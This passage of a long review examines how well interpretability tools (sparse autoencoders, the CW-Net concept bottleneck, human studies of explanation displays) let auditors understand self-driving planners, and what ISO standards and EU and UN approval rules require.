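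Motzkus and Bernhard also replaced individual features with their average values and measured the effect on each output. Features for a car ahead influenced the collision and time-to-collision outputs, especially for paths that would hit that car, as they should. But they also influenced the traffic-light output. They think the planner had learned that a car close ahead often means a junction. The benchmark would not expose this shortcut, because the planner's traffic-light score is 0.999 out of 1.

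They then switched off three features throughout the benchmark.

| Measure (higher is better) | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| TTC check | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score was also higher than the original planner's 0.524, without any retraining. However, progress fell by 0.10. The car drove more cautiously, and a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something or leave the road.

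The size of the improvement is also hard to trust because Motzkus and Bernhard don't report using separate recordings to choose the three features and to compute the score. There are about 2.8 million ways to choose three features from 256, so some combinations will suit a particular set of scenes by luck. They also don't report switching off three other features for comparison.

Even with no features switched off, the paper's SAE scored between 0.418 and 0.552 depending on how many features it had, and the best version also beat the original planner. Switching three features off gave a score of 0.593, which is above that range. But the gain of about 0.10 is smaller than the 0.13 gap between the best and worst versions, so a fair test would repeat the experiment on new recordings.

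The experiment also does not explain what the planner had been responding to. The researchers chose the first feature because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it and influenced several outputs as well. Because they selected all three for their effects, an auditor learns only that removing them helps.

### Responses and effects

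Researchers name a feature after the inputs it responds to, but an auditor also needs to know how it affects the model's output. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*.

The researchers built a planner that receives one front camera image, four seconds of the car's own motion, and the intended route (left, right or straight). It combines these into 384 internal numbers, proposes 50 paths and chooses one. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) also has 384 features, of which 24 are active at a time.

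Many features tended to be active in the same scenes, and the researchers sorted these features into four groups. One group matched left turns, one matched right turns, and the other two matched driving straight, one at low speed and one at high speed. Assigning each scene to its most active group identified the intended route with 98.3% accuracy.

The route was one of the planner's inputs, so the network did not need to work it out from the road. The result confirms only that the SAE preserved this information. The overall accuracy also depends heavily on straight routes, which were the most common. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight routes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that roughly 80% to 90% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often.

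To find out how much the image mattered, the researchers ran 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of three routes and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily. They then divided up the variation in the features:

- The image alone accounted for 14.3%.
- Combinations of the image with the route or motion accounted for another 18.5%.
- The route and motion accounted for the remaining 67% without the image.

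The exact shares depend on which routes and motions the researchers chose. The result is still a useful warning for camera-based planners, because such networks can easily rely on the car's own motion instead of the camera images. An auditor could run this kind of test on any planner whose inputs can be varied separately.

The researchers also edited the images. One program detected objects, a second proposed a change that fitted the scene, and a third redrew the picture. In one example, turning a green light red changed the chosen path from driving on to stopping. In another scene, however, the program that added a stop sign also warped the surroundings and deleted some parked cars, so the features might have responded to those changes instead of the sign.

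The final test compared each feature's response to an edit with its effect on braking when amplified. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, amplifying it should make the car brake harder. Across edits that added a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian, the direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between the size of the response and the size of the effect was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

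Observing the planner in ordinary scenes did not reliably show which way a feature would change its driving. Whether a feature usually appeared with harder or gentler braking predicted the direction of its effect on braking 56.7% of the time. For path curvature, the same method was right 40.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Some individual features behave predictably. Amplifying the best one for braking increased braking in every scene where the researchers tried it. But the averages show that an auditor can't safely infer what a feature does from the images that activate it. These averages also come entirely from open-loop tests.

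### Editing away a collision

*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines three driving world models, which predict both how the scene ahead will develop and how the car should move. Its variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) groups directions into blocks of up to four, because describing something like a car may take several numbers. A block can also affect neighbouring parts of the image, which suits large objects such as roads.

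Averaged over the three models, this method reproduced 75% of the variation in the internal numbers, compared with 68% for an ordinary SAE. The comparison somewhat favours the blocks, because 64 blocks can hold up to 256 numbers, while 64 ordinary features hold only 64. An audit using the blocks would also miss a quarter of the variation, which is a lot.

To check whether blocks matched real objects, the researchers labelled 300 camera images, mostly automatically. They measured how well the best single block marked the right area, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a version trained on 800 scenes, the score was 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars, 0.23 for trucks and buses, and 0.05 for traffic lights. Traffic lights are small and hard to mark exactly, but an auditor could hardly use a block that scored 0.05 to find out whether the car had responded to a traffic light.

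One type of sparse autoencoder reproduced less of the driving model's internal activity than the ordinary type but matched the labelled scenes more closely. An auditor therefore has to test reconstruction and agreement with the labels separately.

The researchers then looked for planned paths that would cause a collision in simulation, and tried to prevent it by editing blocks. They highlight two scenes from one model, SimWAM:

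- In the first, they added to a block associated with cars, and the vehicle approached a box truck more slowly.
- In the second, they removed a block associated with roads, and the vehicle slowed and took a different path past a delivery truck.

Each edit prevented the collision in three runs with different random noise, and the vehicle passed every other driving check.

These edits show that altering a block can change the outcome, but they don't establish why the original plans failed. The researchers chose the edits by trying many options on the same scenes. They used a separate scene to pick a direction for the first edit that would slow the vehicle. That edit still worked when they applied it outside the part of the image that showed the truck, so a general push towards slowing down would explain its success just as well as a better understanding of the truck.

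The edits were also very large. The first was about ten times the size of the model's original activity at that layer, and the second about two and a half times. Edits this large may put a network into a state that never occurs in normal driving, where an auditor can learn little about its usual behaviour from its reactions.

Tao and colleagues ran some of the comparisons missing from the GTRS experiment. None of the three random directions they tried within the car block prevented the first collision, which is good evidence that the chosen direction matters. In the second scene, one of three random changes to the road block also prevented the collision, so that result is less specific to the chosen direction.

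The full set of 16 cases came from SimWAM and a second model. The selected edits prevented the collision in every run in 11 cases, but the vehicle also passed all the other checks every time in only six. In four cases from the second model, the edit always prevented the collision but always caused some other failure.

### Reading single neurons

SAEs became popular because researchers believed that a single neuron usually represents several unrelated concepts. Motzkus and Bernhard take this premise from earlier research, as do Gagvani and colleagues. Neither team reports testing it on its own planner.

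Gagvani and colleagues compared an SAE's features with the planner's original activations by training a small extra network to correct the scores the planner gives its candidate paths. The network reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the recorded one by 3.44% when given the SAE's features and by 2.74% when given the original activations. The original activations therefore held most of the useful information in a form another network could use, but that doesn't mean a person could read them one at a time.

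If single neurons in driving networks turn out to be readable, an auditor could study the planner itself and avoid the errors a reconstruction introduces, such as the drop from 0.524 to 0.496 in GTRS. The auditor would still have to guess from examples what each neuron represents and switch it off to find its effect.

### Leads for an auditor, but no inventory

The most valuable findings so far are dependencies that nobody had asked about, such as the unused rear camera and the link between a car ahead and the traffic-light score. An engineer can turn each into a driving test. A test of the traffic-light link could show the planner a red light while the car ahead drives through it. If the planner follows the car, the dependency is dangerous, even if the feature has been mislabeled.

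Some unexpected dependencies are easier to find by testing a model's driving than by reading its internal numbers. Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles from simulated scenes, which should have made driving easier, but their networks left the road more often.

These tools will not give an auditor a complete list of what influences a planner. Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning. In Gagvani and colleagues' planner, 340 of the 384 features were active in at least one scene, but the four named groups cover only 161 of them.

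The list also depends on how many features the researcher chooses. When Motzkus and Bernhard increased the number from 256 to 1,024, information about the car's own motion and route spread over more features, and the best-matching feature for each quantity matched it less closely. They also warn that a larger SAE may memorise particular scenes. Two auditors could therefore produce different lists from the same planner without either making a mistake.

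An auditor who finds no feature for a pedestrian's gaze cannot conclude that the network ignores gaze, because the information may be spread across several features or lost in the reconstruction. A more direct test would be to edit the pedestrian's gaze in the image and see whether the planned path changes. The auditor would also have to repeat the search for features after each retraining, which can change what the network's internal numbers mean.

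## Whether people judge a driving system better when shown named concepts

With concept bottlenecks, probes and sparse autoencoders, a person still has to read a concept's name, such as "car ahead", and use it to judge the driving system. Only experiments on people can establish whether the names improve that judgment. The most realistic experiment so far showed concepts to a safety driver in a moving robotaxi.

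The display comes from the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which researchers at MIT and the driverless car company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026. CW-Net is a concept bottleneck that engineers add to an already trained planner.

### Adding a bottleneck to a finished planner

The planner in these tests gives each candidate path a score and picks the best one. Most of its network works out a list of internal numbers, h, and a last layer, R, turns them into the score. CW-Net removes that layer and puts two new ones in its place:

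original planner: score = R(h)

CW-Net: score = R′(C(h))

The classifier C gives a probability for each named concept, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The new reward layer R′ receives only those probabilities. The rest of the network is frozen, so the new training does not change it. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and designed it to copy the original planner's decisions.

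Suppose the reward layer lowers a path's reward by 4 times the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" and 6 times the probability of "close to cyclist".

| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.9 | 0.1 | −4.2 |
| Brake | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.8 |

The car brakes because of the first concept, which accounts for the whole difference of 2.4 between the two scores. The cyclist concept lowers both scores by 0.6, so it doesn't affect the choice. If a real cyclist were in the road and the probability stayed at 0.1 for every path, the planner would choose as if no cyclist were there.

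The change reduced driving performance only slightly, with a difference of less than 1% between CW-Net and leading driving algorithms, according to Tomov (2026) in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, adds that the underlying planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". A wrapper that copies such a planner well will also copy many of its gaps, which is an advantage in an audit because the purpose is to find them.

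Two planners with a small average difference in performance can still behave differently in particular scenes. If each fails in 50 scenes out of 1,000, they have the same failure rate even if they fail in entirely different scenes. This doesn't matter if the company deploys the wrapped planner. But if the company drives with the original planner and uses CW-Net only to explain it, an auditor needs to know how often the two choose the same path, especially in the scenes where something went wrong.

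### The cone and the cyclist

The road tests covered parked vehicles, a traffic cone and a cyclist. In the cone and cyclist tests, the safety driver formed a definite explanation of the car's behaviour that was wrong.

The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. CW-Net's display instead showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was no stopped vehicle ahead. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data.

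Removing the cone disproved the driver's theory, and anyone could have done that without a concept display. The display gave the team a reason to try it and suggested a rival theory, much as the decision tree in Pong showed researchers which test to run. The display did not prove the rival theory, but engineers could test it directly because CW-Net's scores feed into the choice of path. They could set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and see whether the car drives on.

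In the cyclist test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the "close to cyclist" score stayed low, so the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a rule-based backup braking system had overridden it each time.

MIT News attributes the fault to a model that "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, however, reports that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not set up the experimental planner to use cyclists as an input.

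This planner already received a symbolic list of named objects instead of camera images, the kind of interface that supporters of engineered features recommend. The list did not alert the driver to the gap. A screen showing everything perception had detected would have included the cyclist and would probably have strengthened the driver's mistaken belief.

An engineer could have found the gap without CW-Net in at least two ways. They could have deleted the cyclist from the recorded objects and checked whether the planned path changed, or logged which component commanded the braking, which would have shown the backup system at work on every approach. Both checks take less work than training a classifier on 130 million scenes. But an engineer would run them only after suspecting a problem with cyclists or the backup, and the low score gave a reason for suspicion while the car was still stopping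 safely and there was little else to prompt it.

### What "causally faithful" covers

The developers call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful. Tomov writes that "if the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test contradicts this, because the backup system, not a concept, triggered the braking. The claim holds for the planner's choice of path, but where other components can overrule the planner, a faithful explanation of its choice can still be wrong about what the car did.

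The guarantee is that the concept scores cause the planner's choice of path, not that they describe the road correctly. A wrong score can still cause a decision, and CW-Net's scores were often wrong. In the first version of the preprint, its classifier had a precision of 23% (the share of reported concepts that were really present) and a recall of 77% (the share of present concepts that it reported). The Rundown notes that the validation results published with the *Nature* paper also contain classification errors.

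Precision is low partly because the concept is rare. Suppose a cyclist is close in 1,000 of 100,000 moments of driving. At 77% recall, the classifier detects 770 of them. At 23% precision, it makes about 3,350 reports in total, of which about 2,580 are false. The classifier is correct in 97% of all moments, but more than three in four of its reports are wrong, so a driver who looked up at each one would soon start ignoring them.

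However, a report that misdescribes the road may still show an auditor accurately how the planner interpreted it. In the cone test, "approaching stopped vehicle" was a classification error, but it was also the most useful thing on the display. A precision figure can't distinguish an error already present in the planner's internal numbers from one the new classifier introduced by misreading sound numbers. Both kinds affect the driving in the wrapped planner, but only the first would in the original, so an engineer who traces a fault to a concept score should check whether the original planner makes the same mistake.

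Missed concepts are harder to interpret. The cyclist score could have been low because the planner took no account of cyclists, or because the classifier overlooked one that the planner did take into account. Suppose a driver starts out believing there is a 1 in 20 chance that the planner ignores cyclists, in which case the score is always low. If the planner does use cyclists, the score is low 23% of the time. After one low score, the chance that the planner ignores them is:

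0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.23) ≈ 0.19

A rise from 5% to 19% is a good reason to slow down near cyclists, but it is far from enough for a diagnosis. Repeated approaches to the same cyclist add less evidence than they seem to, because the classifier will tend to make the same mistake each time. The team needed the follow-up analysis to establish the cause.

Leakage limits the guarantee further, because the reward layer uses the exact probability while a person reads only the label.

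### Predicting what the car will do

The road tests relied on one safety driver's judgement in a few situations, so the researchers also ran studies online. In the first preprint, 120 people rated how far they agreed with a wrong explanation of the car's behaviour. The average was 3.37 for those who had seen CW-Net's concepts and 5.46 for those who had not. This large difference suggests that the concepts can weaken a mistaken belief. But people who believed an incorrect display would also reject a true explanation that it contradicted. Ratings like these measure how persuasive a display is, which is helpful only if the display is usually right.

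The published paper includes tests of people's predictions. The Rundown describes one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and a separate study of situational awareness that analysed data from 99 people who passed attention checks. The second study compared the concepts with a display of speed and steering information, which is a fairer comparison than no display. The researchers report that concepts improved people's predictions, including during surprising events in the second study.

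Nine experts are enough to reveal only a large effect. If each expert is counted only as doing better or worse with the concepts, at least eight must do better for a sign test to reach significance at the usual 5% level. The result for experts matters most to an auditor, who is more like a Motional engineer than a member of the public.

The 99-person study used recordings of a person driving the car manually on public roads. The planner wasn't in control, so no concept score caused the car's movements. If the concepts helped people anticipate those movements, they did so by drawing attention to relevant things in traffic, such as a stopped vehicle ahead. That is useful to a passenger, but a good hazard display could do the same without any connection to the planner.

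A prediction can also be correct for the wrong reason. Before looking at the display, the safety driver in the cyclist test expected the car to stop, and it did. Someone who knew about the backup braking would have made the same prediction, so a study that asks only whether the car will stop would score both as correct. Their predictions would differ only if the backup acted too late, for instance at a higher speed, and in that situation the driver's mistake could kill someone.

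### Noticing when the model is wrong

Research on simpler models gives a reason to test error detection separately. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Participants saw a model with either two features, such as floor area, or eight. Some could see how the model weighed each feature, while others saw a black box. The predictions were the same in every version, so only the presentation differed.

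People who saw the transparent model with two features were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than people who saw a black box. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that participants had too much information to process, and that studying the weights left them less attention for the odd apartment.

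The same thing could happen with the rule "brake when TTC falls below 4 seconds", which lets a car follow 5 metres behind another at equal speed. Anyone who knows the rule can predict that the car won't brake, but they also have to notice the gap to realise that the rule is dangerous. People may even check that the output follows from the rule instead of asking whether the output is sensible.

The apartment experiments give reason for caution about driving displays, but they don't predict how well those displays will work. The participants were members of the public pricing homes, and no one's safety was at stake. CW-Net also displays a different kind of information. Unlike a model's weights, a concept score can conflict with what a person sees, because it describes the present scene. A driver who sees a cyclist through the windscreen and a low cyclist score on the screen can notice the disagreement,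 which may be why the display helped in the cyclist test. To notice such a disagreement, the driver must be watching the road and the display must be short enough to read.

Decision trees for driving have had a more limited test. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), a later and longer paper by Paleja and colleagues, reports that participants rated their trees as easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks. This supports the claim that people can follow a small tree, but the apartment experiments are a good reason not to infer that they would also spot a bad branch in it.

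An experiment on error detection would need recordings of the planner both failing and driving properly. Some participants would see accurate concepts, some deliberately wrong ones, and some none. Each would press a button to take control, and the researchers would record how early they pressed it in the failures and how often they pressed it needlessly. The Rundown points out that nobody has yet established whether CW-Net reduces crashes, and that any insight it gives has to arrive early enough for a person to act on it.

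Studies should count missed failures and needless interventions separately, because overall accuracy can rank someone who misses every failure above someone who catches most of them. Suppose the planner fails in 10 of 100 recordings. Someone who never intervenes is right 90 times. Someone who catches six of the failures but intervenes needlessly in nine of the safe recordings is right 87 times.

### Trust and preference

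Many studies of driving displays measure trust, partly because developers want passengers to accept the cars. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning* (2022) shares that aim. In an online study, 216 people watched a recorded real-world drive with graphics added to a simulated windscreen. The graphics showed what the car had detected, what it predicted other road users would do, what it planned to do, or some combination. The researchers measured trust, mental effort, situation awareness and how safe people felt. Participants judged the prediction graphics to be worse than the detection or planning graphics.

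A carmaker designing a screen for passengers might reasonably leave the predictions out. An auditor would want them most in a case like the Tempe crash, where the car detected the pedestrian early but predicted her path wrongly. People's preferences are therefore poor evidence of what a display for finding faults should contain.

Higher trust isn't a good target either. The safety driver in the cyclist test was right to trust the planner less after seeing the concepts, but the display would have failed on a questionnaire that counts rising trust as success. A better measure is whether people trust the system more in situations it handles well and less in those it handles badly, which again requires recordings of both.

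### Interpretable to whom

The road tests involved a safety driver, the online studies involved engineers and members of the public, and the developers also have passengers in mind. These people need different names for concepts. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that a feature is interpretable only to a particular user for a particular purpose. They distinguish several properties that people tend to group together as "interpretable". A feature may have a name in plain words, refer to something its user can reason about, be traceable to the raw data, or be simple enough for a person to recalculate. Data in a form that suits a model often lacks the first two properties. For instance, engineers may divide all distances by 200, so that a network receives a gap of 40 metres as 0.2.

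These properties can pull apart in driving.

| Question about the feature | Time-to-collision | "Close to cyclist" in CW-Net | A sparse autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a passenger understand the name? | With a short explanation | Yes | Only if a researcher has named it well |
| Can an engineer recalculate the value by hand? | Yes, from gap and closing speed | No | No |
| Can a person dispute the value by looking at the road? | Roughly | Yes | Only if the name is right |

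"Close to cyclist" is the easiest to read, and a driver can compare it with the view ahead, so a concept in plain words suits a safety driver better. A crash investigator is better served by a measured quantity such as time to collision (TTC). TTC takes some explaining, but an investigator who has the gap and the speeds can check a logged value exactly, whereas nobody can work out by hand why the probability of "close to cyclist" was 0.1 and not 0.8.

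Familiar words can mislead because readers assume more than the words state. The label "close to cyclist" gives no distance, and a passenger who sees it on a car's screen may assume that the car will avoid the cyclist.

The Rundown, citing the researchers' project page, reports that drivers needed time to interpret CW-Net's probabilities and that displays in production cars would have to avoid distracting people. The researchers describe CW-Net on that page as a proof of concept, which they tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner.

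A delay like this leaves the driver less room to brake at speed. If the driver in the running example spends 1.5 seconds reading the screen, the gap shrinks from 40 metres to 25 and the TTC falls from 4 seconds to 2.5. The steady braking needed to avoid contact rises from 1.25 to 2 metres per second squared. That is still comfortable, but the driver would have less margin if the car ahead also braked.

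An engineer replaying the same drive can pause it, change a concept score and run the planner again. A long list of probabilities is not a burden in this work, and a wrong score wastes some time rather than causing a late reaction.

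## What vehicle safety standards and approval rules require

A carmaker can't sell a driverless car in the EU until an approval authority has accepted the evidence that it is safe. The assessor has more power than an outside researcher, because the carmaker must hand over documents and submit the car to tests. But the main safety standards and the EU's approval rule focus on how the car behaves and how the company works. They don't require a driving system to use inputs that a person can interpret, although one clause in the EU rule comes close to requiring this.

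Carmakers have to follow approval rules, but standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

### Four standards and a learned braking function

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard by how serious the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily a driver could control it. They then break a safety goal into detailed requirements, write software to meet them, and test the parts before the whole. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) describe this process as a V, with design down one side and testing up the other.

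If the goal is to avoid hitting the car ahead, one requirement might be to brake whenever avoiding contact would take a deceleration of more than 3 metres per second squared. An engineer can trace this requirement to a function in the code and to a test, and can trace a line of code back to its requirement. Engineers can't do this with an end-to-end network, because its braking depends on a huge number of parameters, none of which implements the requirement. Requirements for perception are also hard to write, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like.

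Test coverage is also much less informative for a network. ISO 26262 recommends checking how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. The earlier two-question braking tree has three possible routes, so three tests cover it. A network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph of an empty road could run nearly all of its code. The report would then show almost complete coverage even though nobody had tested the braking.

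ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The Tempe crash was partly of this kind, because the software discarded the pedestrian's history as programmed. Developers look for conditions that trigger these failures, such as low sun or an oddly shaped vehicle. They then improve the system, restrict where it can drive, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. This process suits learned components better than ISO 26262 does, since developers can find and reduce failures without tracing each one to a line of code. Inspecting the network may reveal triggers that nobody had listed, such as the GTRS planner's link between a car ahead and its traffic-light score. But the standard also lets developers look for triggers using simulation and road tests instead.

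ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts these ideas to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It extends safety requirements to the data, so an auditor might ask how many training recordings show someone pushing a bicycle at night, and who checked the labels. The developer combines such evidence with test results to argue that the component is safe enough for its role. Explainability and robustness can both support that argument. However, compliance is voluntary, and ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, before its members agree on a full standard.

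UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, centres on the safety case. For the running example, the main claim might be that the car avoids rear-end collisions on dry roads. The developer splits this into claims about perception, planning and braking, and gives evidence for each. The developer also chooses indicators that would reveal a false claim once the cars are in service, such as how often they brake hard for a vehicle they detected late. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a design, so the evidence could include a formal proof over gap and closing speed or closed-loop tests of an opaque network. Readable inputs make some claims easier to support, but an assessor could still reject the case if perception measures the gap inaccurately.

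All four standards are on the reading list of a UN working group on AI in vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking. The list also includes two documents that directly address explainability. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses it in relation to functional safety. Neither requires carmakers to build explainable systems, because ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary and ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report.

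### What the EU rule requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and an earlier version of ISO 21448, but approval doesn't require compliance with either standard.

EU law has allowed driverless vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves. It does not change the older regulation's clauses on inputs and data recording.

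The manufacturer must supply a safety concept describing how the design keeps the car free of unreasonable risk, whether or not something has failed. Unreasonable risk means more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service. The authority makes spot checks to establish that the argument for the safety concept is "understandable and logical" and that the car implements the concept, but the network itself doesn't have to be understandable.

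The clause closest to a demand for interpretable inputs requires the manufacturer to list "all input and sensed variables", give the working range of each, and describe how each affects the system's behaviour. This is easy for a controller whose inputs are gap and closing speed. For a camera-based network, the manufacturer could write "front camera image" and add that the system uses it to detect road users. That arguably satisfies the wording but gives the assessor almost no information. On a strict reading, every pixel value would need its own entry, and nobody could describe how a single pixel affects the braking.

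EU Regulation 2022/1426 doesn't define "variable". Older UN rules on electronic steering and braking use nearly the same words for the list of variables and their working ranges, but the task was practical there because those systems had only a few sensor signals. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a voluntary guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, comments on the regulation paragraph by paragraph but gives no guidance on this clause.

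An assessor could still put the clause to good use by treating the image, the route and the car's own motion as three variables. Gagvani and colleagues varied each separately to see how much it affected their planner's internal features. An authority would learn much more from a similar test of how each variable affects the planned path than from a list of sensors.

The regulation mentions learning only in a duty to document data processing "if continuous learning algorithms are implemented". This appears to concern systems that keep learning in use, so a network whose parameters are fixed before release would fall outside it.

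Named interfaces matter more in another required test, in which the authority must check how the system reacts to a fault in any individual unit by applying false output signals. In a modular car, an assessor could change the gap in the perception module's output from 40 metres to 80 and see whether an independent checker still stops the car. The regulation defines units as the smallest divisions that the assessment considers. If the manufacturer presents an end-to-end network as one unit, the assessor can falsify only what enters or leaves it. A modular design therefore gives the authority more places to test, but the manufacturer does not have to use one.

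The manufacturer also sets its own safety target and has to justify it. The regulation's suggested example is one death per 10 million hours of operation. This is a hundred times less strict than the target in the paper that introduced RSS, yet demonstrating it on the road would still take about 30 million hours without a death. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest comparing robotaxis with taxis. They warn that records of fatal crashes don't represent competent and careful drivers, so a target based on them may be too lenient. The manufacturer must also show that risk doesn't increase in any safety-relevant type of scenario, so that a good average can't hide a higher risk in one of them.

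The EU rule requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system. The manufacturer must show that it has working processes for design, testing, tracking failures and updating cars after sale. It then receives a certificate valid for up to three years.

### Monitoring after approval

Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must notify authorities of serious crashes without delay. It has a month to report other urgent problems, such as driving outside the approved conditions, and must report on overall performance every year.

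Ciuffo and colleagues expect the manufacturer to identify the root cause of an urgent problem within that month. After the Tempe crash, engineers could identify the faulty rule and rewrite it. With an end-to-end network, engineers may know only that the failure disappeared after they added training data. The regulation does not specify whether an authority should accept that finding as a root cause.

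These duties apply to fully automated vehicles. Cars that steer and overtake under a driver's supervision fall under UN Regulation No. 171. Avenoso (2026), in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, argues that Europe's safety monitoring has not kept up with assisted driving. Avenoso directs the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation.

### Physical thresholds for any design

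A rule that says little about a network's internal workings still needs numbers for the car's behaviour, and many of these are the same quantities that supporters of engineered features recommend. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is a good example. Its original text covered passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, as Lexploria notes. It required the car to avoid a vehicle cutting in ahead if the TTC at that moment was above this threshold:

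threshold = closing speed ÷ 12 m/s² + 0.35 s

The EU regulation for fully automated vehicles has a similar requirement for vehicles and cyclists that cut in. Its published thresholds fit this formula:

threshold = v ÷ (2 × β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the hardest braking the rule assumes, ρ is the delay before braking starts, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, braking at 6 metres per second squared removes the difference in speed in 1.67 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 8.3 metres. At the initial closing speed, 8.3 metres is a TTC of 0.83 seconds. The other terms allow for the delays.

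| Rule | Assumed braking | Allowance for delay | TTC threshold at 10 m/s | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157, original text | 6 m/s² | 0.35 s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| EU rule, standing or unbelted passengers | 2.4 m/s² | 0.16 s | 2.24 s | 22.4 m |
| EU rule, other vehicles | 6 m/s² | 0.25 s | 1.08 s | 10.8 m |

If the car ahead in the running example had just cut in at 40 metres, the TTC of 4 seconds would be well above all three thresholds, so a collision would break any of these rules. The EU requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

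On a test track, the assessor calculates time to collision (TTC) from outside the car. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that current instruments can measure a vehicle's position to within a centimetre. The assessor doesn't need to know whether the network being tested computes TTC at all.

The EU regulation also avoids some of TTC's weaknesses. A separate requirement covers close following at equal speed, which TTC misses. The car must avoid a collision even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and can brake equally hard, a quarter-second delay in braking alone requires a gap of 6.25 metres. For crossing paths, the regulation divides the car's distance from the other road user's line of travel by the car's own speed. In the earlier junction example, this gives 3 seconds, where the usual calculation gave infinity.

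The cut-in thresholds apply "independently of environmental conditions", but they assume braking that ice doesn't allow. Where a car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need a TTC of more than 5 seconds to avoid contact by braking if it were closing at 10 metres per second. The manufacturer would have to rely on steering or exclude icy roads from the conditions in which the car may drive itself. The regulation lets manufacturers use different parameters, but they must document their assumptions and support them with data from cars in service.

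### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its new rules as two closely related texts on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles and recognises approvals from other members. The Global Technical Regulation is also for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

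Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect then unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained to the forum in March (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Manufacturers must still test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the system is at least as safe as a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance figure for proving this.

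This gives manufacturers considerable freedom. One company could support its braking claims with a proof over named inputs, while Wayve could submit the behavioural safety case it favours. The assessor then has to compare very different kinds of evidence. The European Commission's draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), suggests judging test coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules together, because none of these is enough alone.

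Another proposal in the same collection, from the engineering organisation SAE, would require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the driving system during approval testing. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show how it had dealt with the causes before receiving approval. The proposal would give investigators a reason to look inside the system only after a crash. The draft guidance document that accompanies both UN texts explains their requirements and adds no new obligations.

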